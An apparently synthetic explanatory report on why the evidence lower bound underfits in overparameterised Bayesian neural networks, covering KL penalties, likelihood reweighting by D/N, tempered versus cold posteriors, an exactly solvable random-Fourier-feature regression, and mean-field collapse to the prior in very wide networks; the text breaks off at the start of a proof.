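# Why the variational objective favours simpler models in overparameterised Bayesian neural networks, and how reweighting the likelihood relates to cold posteriors

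## The evidence lower bound and how its two terms are weighted

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes an ordinary network as a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the layer below by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct labels of a set of examples. D is the number of weights and N is the number of labelled training examples. Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning that D is much larger than N. For example, an image classifier with over 20 million weights may have only a thousand labelled pictures to learn from.

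Many settings of an overparameterised network's weights fit the same labels but can disagree about new inputs. Bayesian methods average over these settings instead of choosing one. Computing the exact average is infeasible for networks of practical size, so researchers often use variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the weights by maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The ELBO combines a term that rewards fit to the data with a penalty for every weight whose distribution departs from an initial assumption, called the prior. With many weights and few labels, the penalty can outweigh the fit term. The best-scoring distribution then barely differs from the prior, and the network fits even its training data worse than it could. A common remedy is to multiply the fit term by a number above one. This resembles the use of "cold posteriors", a practice best known from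 work with sampling algorithms that do not use the ELBO.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and evidence

The initial assumption is the prior p(w), a distribution over the whole set of weights w before anyone has looked at the data. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight. The likelihood p(y | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the N observed labels y. For a classifier it is a product of N probabilities, one for each correct label. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data are in:

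p(w | y) = p(y | w) p(w) / p(y)

A Bayesian neural network predicts the label of a new input by averaging the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, liken this to an ensemble of infinitely many networks. In practice, a program draws some weight vectors at random and averages their outputs. Ordinary training is close to a special case, because training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, finds the single most probable weight vector w under a Gaussian prior.

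The denominator p(y) is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It depends on the hyperparameters of the prior and the likelihood, such as the prior variance and the noise level. Higher evidence is a reason to favour one hyperparameter setting over another, and this comparison inherently favours simpler models.

Suppose one model of a coin fixes the probability of heads at 1/2, and another treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The fair-coin model gives every sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. The flexible model gives a particular sequence with five heads a probability of 1/2,772, and a particular sequence with nine heads 1/110. Five heads therefore favour the fair-coin model by a factor of 2.7, and nine heads favour the flexible model by a factor of 9.3. Each model's probabilities must sum to one over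 all possible sequences, and the flexible model places much of that total on lopsided sequences, so it gives a lower probability than the simple model to data that the simple model fits well.

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, stress that if we could maximise the evidence p(y) by gradient ascent, a single training run on all the data would be enough to choose the hyperparameters, without a validation set or a separate run for each candidate. For a large network, however, p(y) is an integral over millions of dimensions.

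### Deriving the bound

Variational inference picks a family of tractable distributions and looks for the member q(w) closest to the posterior. A mean-field q treats all weights as independent. An isotropic Gaussian q also gives them one shared variance, which leaves only D means and a single variance to learn. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)],

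where E_q denotes an average over weights drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, rearranged as p(y) = p(y | w) p(w) / p(w | y), which holds for every w. Take logarithms, add and subtract ln q(w), and average over q:

ln p(y) = E_q[ln p(y | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

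The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on the log evidence:

ELBO(q) = E_q[ln p(y | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) ≤ ln p(y)

Both remaining terms are computable. The expected log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data, and it can be estimated by sampling weights from q. The KL term measures how far q is from the prior, and it has a simple formula when both are Gaussian.

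When the hyperparameters are fixed, ln p(y) is constant, so raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior. When the hyperparameters are optimised too, the ELBO can rise either because the evidence rises or because the gap KL(q ‖ posterior) shrinks. A setting with high evidence can therefore have a lower ELBO than one with less evidence if q cannot match the shape of its posterior. The gap vanishes where the posterior equals the prior, since a Gaussian q can match a Gaussian prior exactly. The evidence already favours simpler models, and the restricted family of q adds a separate bias towards the prior.

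### The price of moving one weight

Take a single weight with prior mean μ and prior variance λ, and let q give it mean m and variance σ². Its contribution to the KL term is

½ (σ²/λ + (m − μ)²/λ − 1 − ln(σ²/λ)).

For a mean-field q, the KL divergence is the sum of the contributions from the D weights. The term in m is a squared penalty, so moving the mean by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat. The remaining terms grow as σ shrinks below the prior standard deviation. Under a prior with variance 1, shrinking σ from 1 to 0.1 adds ½ (0.01 − 1 + 4.605), or about 1.81 nats. The table gives the increase for other values of σ, with the mean unchanged, and the total if σ changes by the same amount for all 23.5 million weights of a network. That is roughly the size of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, without its final layer.

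| σ under a unit prior | Nats per weight | Nats for 23.5 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | about 2,360 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | about 243,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.318 | about 7.5 million |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | about 42.5 million |
| 0.01 | 4.11 | about 96.5 million |

### A ceiling on the KL term

How much of this can the data pay for? Let q be the member of the family with the highest ELBO, and suppose that the prior also belongs to the family, as a Gaussian prior normally does. Then q scores at least as well as the prior. The prior's own KL term is zero, so

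E_q[ln p(y | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) ≥ E_prior[ln p(y | w)],

and after rearranging,

KL(q ‖ prior) ≤ E_q[ln p(y | w)] − E_prior[ln p(y | w)].

The KL divergence between the best q and the prior can be no larger than the gain in expected log-likelihood from using q instead of the prior. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) use this bound in a proof about wide networks in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. They show that, for several common likelihoods and bounded labels, the gain is at most a constant times N, however wide the network is. The KL divergence is a sum over D weights, so this limit applies to the total for all the weights and does not rise as the network gets wider.

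Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels from ten classes. Uniform guessing gives each correct label a probability of 1/10, and a perfect classifier gives it 1, so the most a classifier can improve on guessing is 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,303 nats of log-likelihood. Giving each of 23.5 million weights a standard deviation of 0.1 adds over 42 million nats to the KL term. If the KL term could rise by only 2,303 nats, about 1,270 weights could have that standard deviation. Spread evenly over all the weights, the same rise would reduce each standard deviation from 1 to about 0.99.

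The baseline in the inequality is the prior, which may predict worse than the uniform guessing used in the illustration. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew networks from a standard Gaussian prior and found that each gave nearly the same concentrated class probabilities to every training image. Each confident wrong answer has a log loss far above ln 10, so the gain over such a prior can far exceed 2,303 nats.

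For a mean-field q, a different comparison again gives a low upper bound on the KL term. Consider a candidate that keeps every weight at the prior except those of the final layer, which it concentrates near zero. If the inputs to that layer are of moderate size, the network guesses almost uniformly. In a ten-class ResNet-50 the final layer has 20,480 weights, and bringing them all to σ = 0.01 adds about 84,000 nats to the KL term. The best q must do at least as well as this candidate, so its KL term can be at most about 86,000 nats, or about 0.2 per cent of the 42 million. The argument does not cover an isotropic q, which cannot concentrate the weights of one layer alone.

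### Multiplying the likelihood

The direct way to raise the budget is to multiply the log-likelihood by a factor κ:

κ E_q[ln p(y | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Setting κ = 1 gives the ordinary ELBO. Harvey and colleagues observe that when κ is a whole number, the formula is the ELBO for a dataset with κ copies of every example. The copies carry no new information, so a κ above 1 counts the same evidence more than once.

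Many papers leave the likelihood alone and multiply the KL term by a number below one. The two practices are equivalent, because

κ E_q[ln p(y | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) = κ { E_q[ln p(y | w)] − (1/κ) KL(q ‖ prior) }.

Multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change where its maximum lies, so the same q, and the same hyperparameters if one learns them too, maximise both versions. The first version's value and gradients are κ times those of the second, so it may need a smaller learning rate. With κ above 1, the expression in braces can exceed ln p(y), so it is no longer a lower bound on the evidence of the actual data.

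By the same comparison with the prior, the ceiling on the KL term rises to κ times the gain in expected log-likelihood. In the example above, κ = 23,500 raises the ceiling from 2,303 nats to about 54 million, enough to give every weight a standard deviation of 0.1. This κ equals D/N, the multiplier that Harvey and colleagues recommend in their data-emphasised ELBO. A higher ceiling allows q to move further from the prior but doesn't guarantee that it will, and whether q then predicts well on new inputs has to be tested by experiment.

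Reweighting also changes the distribution that q approximates. Wenzel and colleagues prove that maximising the reweighted objective brings q as close as its family allows to the distribution

p_tempered(w) ∝ p(y | w)^(1/T) p(w), with T = 1/κ.

This is a tempered posterior, and T is its temperature. A cold posterior raises the prior to the same power as the likelihood, with T below 1:

p_cold(w) ∝ [p(y | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

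An example with one weight and one measurement shows how tempering differs from cooling. The weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement is 1 with noise variance 1. The ordinary posterior then has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. At T = 0.1, the tempered posterior has mean 0.91 and variance 0.09, while the cold posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.05. Both are sharper than the ordinary posterior, but tempering also increases the influence of the data relative to the prior. Cooling leaves the peak where it was, even if it fits the data badly.

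With a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior equals a tempered one with a rescaled prior variance, as Aitchison (2020) points out in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*. Raising a Gaussian with variance λ to the power 1/T gives a Gaussian with variance Tλ, up to a constant. The cold posterior in the example is therefore the tempered posterior for a prior variance of 0.1. A researcher who tunes both the prior variance and the temperature can reach the same distributions with either kind of posterior, but if the prior is fixed, the two differ.

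Papers use the names inconsistently. Aitchison and *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) reserve "tempered" for posteriors in which only the likelihood is reweighted, as this report does. Wenzel and colleagues, who found that networks often predict best at some T below 1, distinguish "partially" from "fully" tempered energies, while *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) treats "cold" as the T < 1 case of "tempered".

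### Early variational networks

The objective entered neural network research as a data compression problem. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and then its errors, and the best network gives the shortest total message. To shorten the part that describes the weights, the sender uses random bits to draw them from q. The receiver later reruns the learning algorithm, reconstructs q and recovers those random bits, so they are subtracted from the message length. The expected length of the weights' description is then exactly KL(q ‖ prior). Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this bits-back argument to Wallace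 in 1990 and explain that the same objective is both a code length and a bound on the evidence.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a network with 521 weights, trained on 105 molecules to predict their effectiveness. The prior was a mixture of five Gaussians, which they fitted together with the weights. With the weight cost at full strength from the start, the optimiser quickly made all the weights equal and predicted the average for every molecule. To avoid this, they multiplied the weight cost by 0.05 at first, which amounts to κ = 20, and raised the factor to 1 in steps. The best of five runs had a relative error of 0.286 on test data, where 1 means no better than guessing the average. Carefully tuned weight decay gave 0.317, and training with no penalty gave 0.967. The trivial solution, with an error of about 1, still had the lowest total cost, which Hinton and van Camp called "a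 serious embarrassment". Since the cost factor ended at 1, the useful network can only have been a local optimum of the ordinary objective, which the optimiser reached because of the gradual schedule.

*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) used random sampling in place of the exact integrals that had confined earlier work to small networks. Graves trained a speech recogniser with 139,536 weights on 3,696 utterances and learned the mean and variance of the prior through the same objective. A Gaussian q gave the lowest phoneme error rate in the comparison, 23.8 per cent, against 27.1 for plain maximum likelihood. With single values for the weights, a learned Gaussian prior gave 35.1 per cent, apparently because the prior became far too narrow. In the Gaussian version, the KL term averaged only 0.53 bits per weight, about 0.37 nats, and deleting 78 per cent of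 the weights and retraining gave an error of 23.3 per cent. Learning hyperparameters through the ELBO clearly did not fail with the Gaussian q. One likely reason is that each utterance carries a whole sequence of phoneme labels, so the data could support a much larger KL term than a count of 3,696 suggests.

Blundell and colleagues made the method simple to use with standard training software. Each step draws Gaussian noise ε, sets a weight to m + σε, and passes the usual gradients back to m and σ. They also spread the KL term unevenly over the batches of a training pass, halving its share from each batch to the next, but the shares add up to one, so κ stays at 1. They kept the prior fixed because they found learning its parameters by gradient to "yield worse results". Their explanation is that a prior has few parameters and adapts quickly, so it fits the poor initial weights and then penalises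 moving away from them.

Harvey and colleagues note that Blundell's group published no concrete comparison. Their alternative explanation is that the ELBO itself is highest for a model that underfits when D is much larger than N and q is too simple. The molecule experiment supports this view, since the trivial solution there had the best ELBO and was not just a local optimum. Both mechanisms could operate in the same training run.

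*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) measures how well image classifiers compress their training labels. Variational methods did poorly "even for their own objective" compared with a prequential code, which trains a network on the labels already sent and uses it to encode the next ones. With the prequential code, networks with many parameters compressed the labels well. A large D therefore does not prevent a short description of the data, and the problem probably lies in the simple q and the description length it adds for each weight.

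## A regression model that can be solved exactly

For most neural networks, nobody can compute the evidence, so it is hard to tell whether underfitting comes from the evidence itself or from the restricted family of q. Harvey and colleagues therefore study a linear regression model in which the evidence, the exact posterior and the best isotropic q all have formulas, for any number of weights.

### Random Fourier features

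The regression approximates a Gaussian process, a standard model that places a prior directly on functions. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = σ_k² exp(−|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²)).

The output scale σ_k sets the typical size of the function, and the length-scale ℓ sets the distance over which it changes. Fitting a Gaussian process exactly takes time proportional to N³. Random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, replace the Gaussian process with a linear model that takes time proportional to N to fit.

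The model turns each input into D features. Feature r is

φ_r(x) = σ_k √(2/D) cos(a_r·x/ℓ + b_r),

where a_r is a random draw from a standard Gaussian and b_r is a random angle between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed once drawn. The prediction is the weighted sum w·φ(x), so there is one weight for each feature. Every weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label is the prediction plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_y².

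The features reproduce the kernel because 2 cos α cos β = cos(α + β) + cos(α − β). In the product φ(x)·φ(x′), the first cosine averages to zero over the random angles, and the second averages to exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²)) over the Gaussian draws. Let Φ be the N × D matrix whose rows are the features of the training inputs. As D grows, ΦΦᵀ approaches a fixed N × N matrix K of kernel values for every pair of training inputs. Harvey and colleagues prove this for any σ_k and ℓ, so a program can adjust both by gradient ascent.

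The exact posterior is Gaussian, with

covariance Σ = (I + ΦᵀΦ/σ_y²)⁻¹ and mean ΣΦᵀy/σ_y².

N examples can constrain the weights along at most N independent directions. Along the remaining directions, the posterior variance stays at its prior value of 1. For N = 20 and D = 1,024, the data leave at least 1,004 directions unconstrained.

### One variance for all directions

An isotropic q must use a single variance σ_q² for all D directions. The part of the reweighted ELBO that depends on this variance is

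−½ [κ σ_q² tr(ΦΦᵀ)/σ_y² + Dσ_q² − D ln σ_q²],

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term with κ is the fit lost because the weights are random, and the other two come from the KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best variance:

σ_q² = D / (D + κ tr(ΦΦᵀ)/σ_y²)

Every diagonal entry of K equals σ_k², so the trace is close to Nσ_k² however many features there are. Letting D grow while N, σ_k and σ_y stay fixed gives the two lemmas of Harvey and colleagues. At κ = 1, the best variance tends to 1, the variance of the prior (Lemma 1). At κ = D/N, it tends to 1/(1 + σ_k²/σ_y²), which is always below 1 (Lemma 2).

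With N = 20, σ_k = 1 and σ_y = 0.1, tr(K)/σ_y² is 2,000. At κ = 1, the best variance is 1,024/3,024, or about 0.34, for D = 1,024 features and about 0.998 for a million. At κ = D/N, it is 1/101, or about 0.0099, in both cases. The ordinary ELBO gives exactly the same value for a model with 20 weights, so the multiplier undoes the effect of having more weights than labels.

At κ = 1, σ_q² is the harmonic mean of the exact posterior's variances along D perpendicular directions. Small values strongly affect a harmonic mean, so 20 narrow directions out of 1,024 can bring it down to 0.34. The same 20 directions out of a million would barely lower it.

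Giving each weight its own variance barely helps, because the data constrain directions that mix many weights. For a mean-field q, the best variance of weight r is 1/(1 + (ΦᵀΦ)_rr/σ_y²), and with these features (ΦᵀΦ)_rr cannot exceed 2Nσ_k²/D. With a million features and the numbers above, no weight's best variance is below 0.996.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) isolates this dilution in a regression whose inputs all lie on one diagonal line, with every coordinate equal. The data then constrain only one direction, to which every weight contributes equally. The best mean-field q gives predictions close to the exact ones with two input dimensions, but with 1,024 its predictions are almost indistinguishable from the prior's, even though the exact posterior is still sharply concentrated. Odgers and colleagues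 prove that q's predictive variance converges to the prior's at every input as the number of dimensions grows.

### The same model under the exact evidence

The evidence for this regression is a Gaussian density for the N labels, with mean zero and covariance ΦΦᵀ + σ_y²I. The features enter only through ΦΦᵀ, so adding more of them has almost no effect once this matrix is close to K. Writing K for ΦΦᵀ, the log evidence is

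ln p(y) = −½ N ln(2πσ_y²) − ½ yᵀ(K + σ_y²I)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(I + K/σ_y²).

The last term is a complexity penalty, which grows with the range of label patterns that the model can produce. Substituting the best mean and the best variance into the ordinary ELBO for an isotropic q gives

ELBO = −½ N ln(2πσ_y²) − ½ yᵀ(K + σ_y²I)⁻¹y − ½ D ln(1 + tr(K)/(Dσ_y²)).

The evidence and the ELBO differ only in their complexity penalty. For a given trace, the determinant in the evidence is largest when all N eigenvalues of K are equal, so the evidence's penalty is at most ½N ln(1 + tr(K)/(Nσ_y²)). In the example, this bound is 10 ln 101, or about 46 nats, for any D. The ELBO's penalty rises with D towards tr(K)/(2σ_y²), which is 1,000 nats in the example.

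| Number of weights D | Best σ_q² at κ = 1 | Complexity penalty in the ELBO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0099 | 46 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 152 |
| 1,024 | 0.34 | 554 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 912 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.998 | 999 |

At D = 1,024, about 339 of the 554 nats are lost fit, because the random weights blur the predictions, and about 216 are KL divergence caused by the narrower variance. With a million weights, the KL term falls to about one nat and nearly the whole penalty is lost fit. An overparameterised model can therefore have a small KL term and a very loose bound.

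With a full covariance matrix, q can match the posterior exactly. The best ELBO then equals the log evidence, and the excess penalty disappears at every D. In this model, the excess therefore comes entirely from restricting q's covariance, not from the evidence.

The formula also shows why D/N is a natural multiplier. Reweighting the likelihood by κ and then dividing the whole objective by κ changes the penalty to (D/2κ) ln(1 + κ tr(K)/(Dσ_y²)). At κ = D/N, the penalty no longer grows with D and equals ½N ln(1 + tr(K)/(Nσ_y²)), which is the upper bound on the evidence's penalty.

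Both ELBOs still differ from the evidence in how they treat the length-scale ℓ. A shorter length-scale makes the function's values at different inputs more independent, which brings the eigenvalues of K closer together and raises the evidence's complexity penalty. The trace of K does not depend on ℓ, so with an isotropic q neither the ordinary nor the data-emphasised ELBO has a complexity penalty for a short length-scale, and only their fit terms can vary with ℓ.

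### Fixed and learned hyperparameters

When σ_k, σ_y and ℓ are fixed and κ = 1, the mean and variance of q appear in separate terms of the ELBO, so a poor variance does not affect the best mean. The best mean is the exact posterior mean whether q is isotropic or mean-field, so predictions made from the mean alone are correct.

However, the isotropic q is much too uncertain near the data and too confident far from it. Since φ(x)·φ(x) is close to σ_k² at every input, q gives its predictions nearly the same variance, σ_q²σ_k², everywhere. In the example with D = 1,024, this variance is 0.34, a standard deviation of 0.58. The exact posterior's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is below σ_y² = 0.01, and it returns to 1 far from the data.

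Odgers and colleagues prove a similar pattern for a mean-field q in linear regression with an isotropic prior. Its predictive variance is never smaller than the exact one when averaged over the training inputs, and never larger when averaged over inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction. Mean-field approximations do underestimate uncertainty in the weights, as textbooks usually warn. But new inputs often resemble the training inputs, and for those the approximation overestimates predictive uncertainty on average.

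Learning the hyperparameters brings the error into the mean. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, analyse a procedure that improves q and the hyperparameters in turn, each time with the exact optimum for one quantity given the others. Its update for the noise is

σ_y² = mean squared residual + average predictive variance at the training inputs,

where a residual is the difference between a label and the mean prediction. Excess variance in q thus enters the model as extra noise. With the isotropic q above and D = 1,024, one update would raise σ_y² from 0.01 to at least 0.34. The same excess appears in the denominator of the update for the output scale, and so shrinks the function. On the next round, the posterior mean for a noisier model with a smaller output scale follows the labels less closely.

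Comparing two output scales in the limit of very large D, with the noise kept at σ_y = 0.1, shows how strongly the ELBO favours the simpler model. If the 20 labels have a mean square of 0.5, roughly that of a sine wave, then setting σ_k = 0 makes the function zero everywhere, with an error term of 20 × 0.5 / (2 × 0.01) = 500 nats and no complexity penalty. With σ_k = 1 the penalty alone is 1,000 nats, so the ELBO is higher for σ_k = 0. Under the evidence, the complexity penalty for σ_k = 1 is at most 46 nats, and the fit term adds about 10 more if the labels are typical of the model, so σ_k = 1 scores much higher than σ_k = 0. Output scales between 0 and 1 can have a higher ELBO than either extreme, so learning σ_k through the ELBO need not make the function zero everywhere.

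For a given length-scale, the gap between the log evidence and the best isotropic ELBO depends on the other hyperparameters only through the ratio σ_k²/σ_y², and grows with it. The ratio that maximises the ELBO is therefore no larger than the one that maximises the evidence.

Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes reach a similar result for a mean-field q, using a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to σ_k²/σ_y². They prove that a lower ratio always gives a higher squared error on the training set. They also prove that, from the same starting point, one round of updates with a mean-field q leads to a lower ratio and a higher training error than one round with a full covariance. This holds even if the round starts from the correct hyperparameters. The theorems compare only single rounds, so the effect of many rounds has to be tested by experiment.

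A model with 1,024 random Fourier features was fitted to each of 500 datasets of 20 points, drawn from a Gaussian process with σ_k = 1 and σ_y = 0.1. Every run started from the true values and continued for 1,000 rounds. The mean-field q underestimated the ratio on average, as did a q whose covariance was a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of limited rank. The bias faded as the rank approached 1,024 and disappeared with a full covariance. With 100 features and up to 10,000 examples, the mean-field estimate moved steadily closer to the true value as N increased.

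Learning the prior variance as well made the underestimate worse. A mean-field q has too little total variance across the weights, and the update for the prior variance is an average that includes this total, so the learned prior variance is too low. Lowering the prior variance has the same effect on the function as lowering the output scale.

A restricted q does not always lead to a simpler model. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes also tried a low-rank covariance with only a tiny fixed variance added on the diagonal. This q has almost no variance outside a small set of directions, so it underestimates the predictive variance at the training inputs. As a result, the noise estimate was too low, the output scale was too high, and the model overfitted. The effect of q on the hyperparameters therefore depends on whether it makes the predictions on the training data too uncertain or too certain. Harvey,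 Pleiss and Hughes know of no practical use of this low-rank family for neural networks.

### The sine-wave experiment

Harvey and colleagues tested the multiplier on 20 points from y = sin(3x) plus noise of variance 0.01, with D = 1,024 features. They learned σ_k, ℓ and an isotropic q together by gradient ascent, once with the ordinary ELBO and once with κ = D/N = 51.2. For reference, they fitted a Gaussian process with its exact posterior and chose its σ_k and ℓ by maximising the evidence. Two other models used a single best weight vector, a fixed length-scale of 1 or 20, and an output scale chosen on validation data.

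The length-scale of 20, taken from the released code of earlier work that attached such features to neural networks, gave a much worse fit than a length-scale of 1. The ordinary ELBO led to severe underfitting. With κ = 51.2, the learned model was the closest of the four to the Gaussian process, even though its q was still isotropic. Harvey and colleagues judged the fits from plots of a single small dataset, so the experiment illustrates the lemmas but does not measure the general size of the gain. Their tests on pretrained neural networks are much more extensive.

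They also plotted the predictions for κ = 1, 6, 51.2, 181 and 1,024. For these plots they computed the expected log-likelihood from its formula instead of estimating it from random weights. At κ = 1 the result was slightly better than in the main experiment, so some of the underfitting there may have come from sampling noise during training. If σ_k stayed at 1 and σ_y at 0.1, the best variance for these five multipliers would be 0.34, 0.079, 0.0099, 0.0028 and 0.0005. The variance formula shows no threshold at D/N, and larger multipliers continue to narrow q.

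The fit at κ = 51.2 clearly had too little uncertainty far from the data, as Harvey and colleagues acknowledge. An isotropic q cannot avoid this, because its predictive variance is nearly the same at every input. With σ_k = 1 and σ_y = 0.1, the variance is about 0.0099 both among the training points and far from them, where the exact value is 1. Any κ large enough to correct the variance among the training points makes the variance far from them even less accurate.

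### What the multiplier does to the mean

Multiplying the likelihood also moves the mean of q. A Gaussian log-likelihood multiplied by κ has the same dependence on the weights as one with noise variance σ_y²/κ. The mean prediction at a new input x is therefore

k(x)ᵀ (K + (σ_y²/κ) I)⁻¹ y,

where k(x) lists the kernel's values between x and the training inputs. At κ = 51.2, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 has the same effect on the mean as one of 0.014 would have in the ordinary posterior.

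Suppose the prior gives some pattern across the 20 labels a variance of 0.01, equal to that of the noise. The exact posterior mean then reproduces half of the pattern and leaves the other half as noise. At κ = 51.2 the mean reproduces 98 per cent of it, so it follows random errors in the labels much more closely. Lemma 2 does not rule this out, because it covers only the variance of q. As D grows with N fixed, the recommended κ grows without limit, and for fixed hyperparameters the mean gets ever closer to passing through every label. Learning the hyperparameters can partly offset this, for instance by reducing the output scale.

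Cooling the posterior avoids the shift. For a fixed Gaussian model, Odgers and colleagues show that the best mean-field approximation to a cold posterior has the same mean at every temperature T, while all its variances are multiplied by T. The same holds for an isotropic q. In the example with D = 1,024, a temperature of about 0.029 would reduce σ_q² from 0.34 to 0.0099. They prefer cooling to tempering because they aim to reproduce the exact posterior's predictions, but they still recommend tempering when the model is wrong, for example in its likelihood.

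No single temperature corrects the variance everywhere. In the diagonal-line regression, lowering the temperature T below 1 improved predictions for new points on the line, and the best T was much lower with 1,024 dimensions than with two. With 1,024 dimensions, lowering T too far did much less harm than leaving it at 1. For test points perpendicular to the line, the best T was above 1 with two dimensions and near 1 with 1,024.

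Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on several real regression datasets, using 500 fixed nonlinear features and comparing the approximate predictions with the exact ones. By every distance measure they used, the best temperature was below 1 for inputs like the training data. It was always higher for inputs unlike the training data, and often above 1. These comparisons either assume the model's prior and likelihood are correct or compare the approximation with the model's own exact predictions, so a benefit from cooling does not by itself show that the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

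Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes found with the 1,024-feature model that tempering and cooling can both counteract the bias towards noise when the hyperparameters are learned too. Tempering changes the model's effective noise level. Cooling leaves the model's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged but shrinks the variance of q, which reduces the excess that the updates would otherwise turn into noise. Both methods needed tuning, and the best temperature depended on how closely the chosen family of q could match the exact posterior.

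## Very wide networks whose best approximation returns to the prior

The regression model above learns one weight per feature and keeps the features fixed. A neural network also learns the weights that produce its features, which can make the underfitting worse. In the regression with fixed hyperparameters, a mean-field q had the wrong variance but the exact posterior mean. In a very wide network, the mean can return to the prior too, in which case the trained network predicts as if it had seen no data.

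### Hidden units that stop contributing

Trippe and Turner (2018) reported an early sign of this behaviour in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained a small network, with one layer of 50 hidden units, on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 examples with 13 inputs each. After training with a mean-field q, 39 of the 50 units no longer affected the output. For each of these units, q concentrated the output weight tightly around zero and matched the prior exactly on all the incoming weights. They call this over-pruning.

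The KL formula for a single weight shows how pruning can raise the ELBO. Under a prior with variance 1, reducing the standard deviation of one output weight to 0.01 adds 4.11 nats to the KL. The unit then has no influence on the predictions, so its 13 incoming weights and its bias can stay at the prior and add nothing. If those 14 parameters each needed a standard deviation of 0.1 for the unit to be useful, they would add about 25 nats.

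During training the ELBO rose steadily, but the predictions improved at first and then got worse. This happened on the training set as well as the test set, so the network was underfitting. To test whether poor optimisation was the cause, Trippe and Turner generated 5, 25 or 100 data points from networks of the same design and started q at the true weights with small variances. Many units still dropped out, though fewer did with more data. The fitted functions consisted of a few steps, one for each surviving unit. With so few data points, the exact posterior would be broad for most output weights, whereas q was tightly concentrated around zero.

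Trippe and Turner also compared three Gaussian families for q on six small regression datasets: one with variances fixed in advance, the usual mean-field family with learned variances, and one with a full covariance matrix within each layer. Each family contains the one before it, so for a given prior the best ELBO cannot fall from one to the next. Yet the full-covariance family gave the worst test predictions on every dataset. On the yacht data, with 308 examples, the average test log-likelihoods were −0.70, −1.00 and −2.26 nats, in the same order. With fixed variances, q cannot concentrate an output weight at zero, so it cannot prune.

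On the other five datasets, fixed and learned variances performed about equally well. The full-covariance runs also didn't use the gradient noise reduction technique that the other two used, which may partly explain their poor result. The comparison still shows that a higher ELBO need not mean better predictions.

Blundell and colleagues deleted 98 per cent of the weights of a variational network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its error rose only from 1.24 to 1.39 per cent. Trippe and Turner suspect that over-pruning, which they regard as a shortcoming of variational inference, explains such results.

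### The limit of infinite width

Coker and colleagues prove what happens to the best mean-field q as a network becomes infinitely wide. Let M be the width, meaning the number of units in each hidden layer, and let n be the number of inputs. With one hidden layer, their network computes

f(x) = (1/√M) Σ_j v_j g(u_j·x/√n + b_j),

where the sum runs over the M hidden units. Unit j has incoming weights u_j, a bias b_j and an output weight v_j, and g is the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function in each unit. Every weight and bias has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor 1/√M keeps the prior variance of the output finite as the width grows. Deeper networks apply the same scaling in each layer.

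Under this scaling, the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as M grows, which Neal showed in 1996 for one hidden layer. The exact posterior approaches the posterior of that Gaussian process. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) notes that Bayesian inference in this limit amounts to regression with a kernel fixed in advance. An infinitely wide network therefore doesn't learn features, but its exact posterior still fits the data.

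The theorem for the best mean-field q mainly requires that the labels have Gaussian noise and that the activation function has a bounded slope and is odd, meaning g(−a) = −g(a), as tanh is. Then, for any fixed dataset and any number of hidden layers, the predictive distribution of the best q converges to that of the prior as the network gets wider. The result extends to the sigmoid, which is an odd function plus a constant. If the output has its own bias, the network can still learn a constant shift, such as the average label.

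The theorem concerns the q with the highest ELBO, so poor optimisation cannot explain the failure. By contrast, *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (2026) traces a similar collapse to a problem with optimisation in deep Gaussian processes, which stack several Gaussian processes in layers.

### Why the data lose their influence

The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow with one hidden layer and no output bias.

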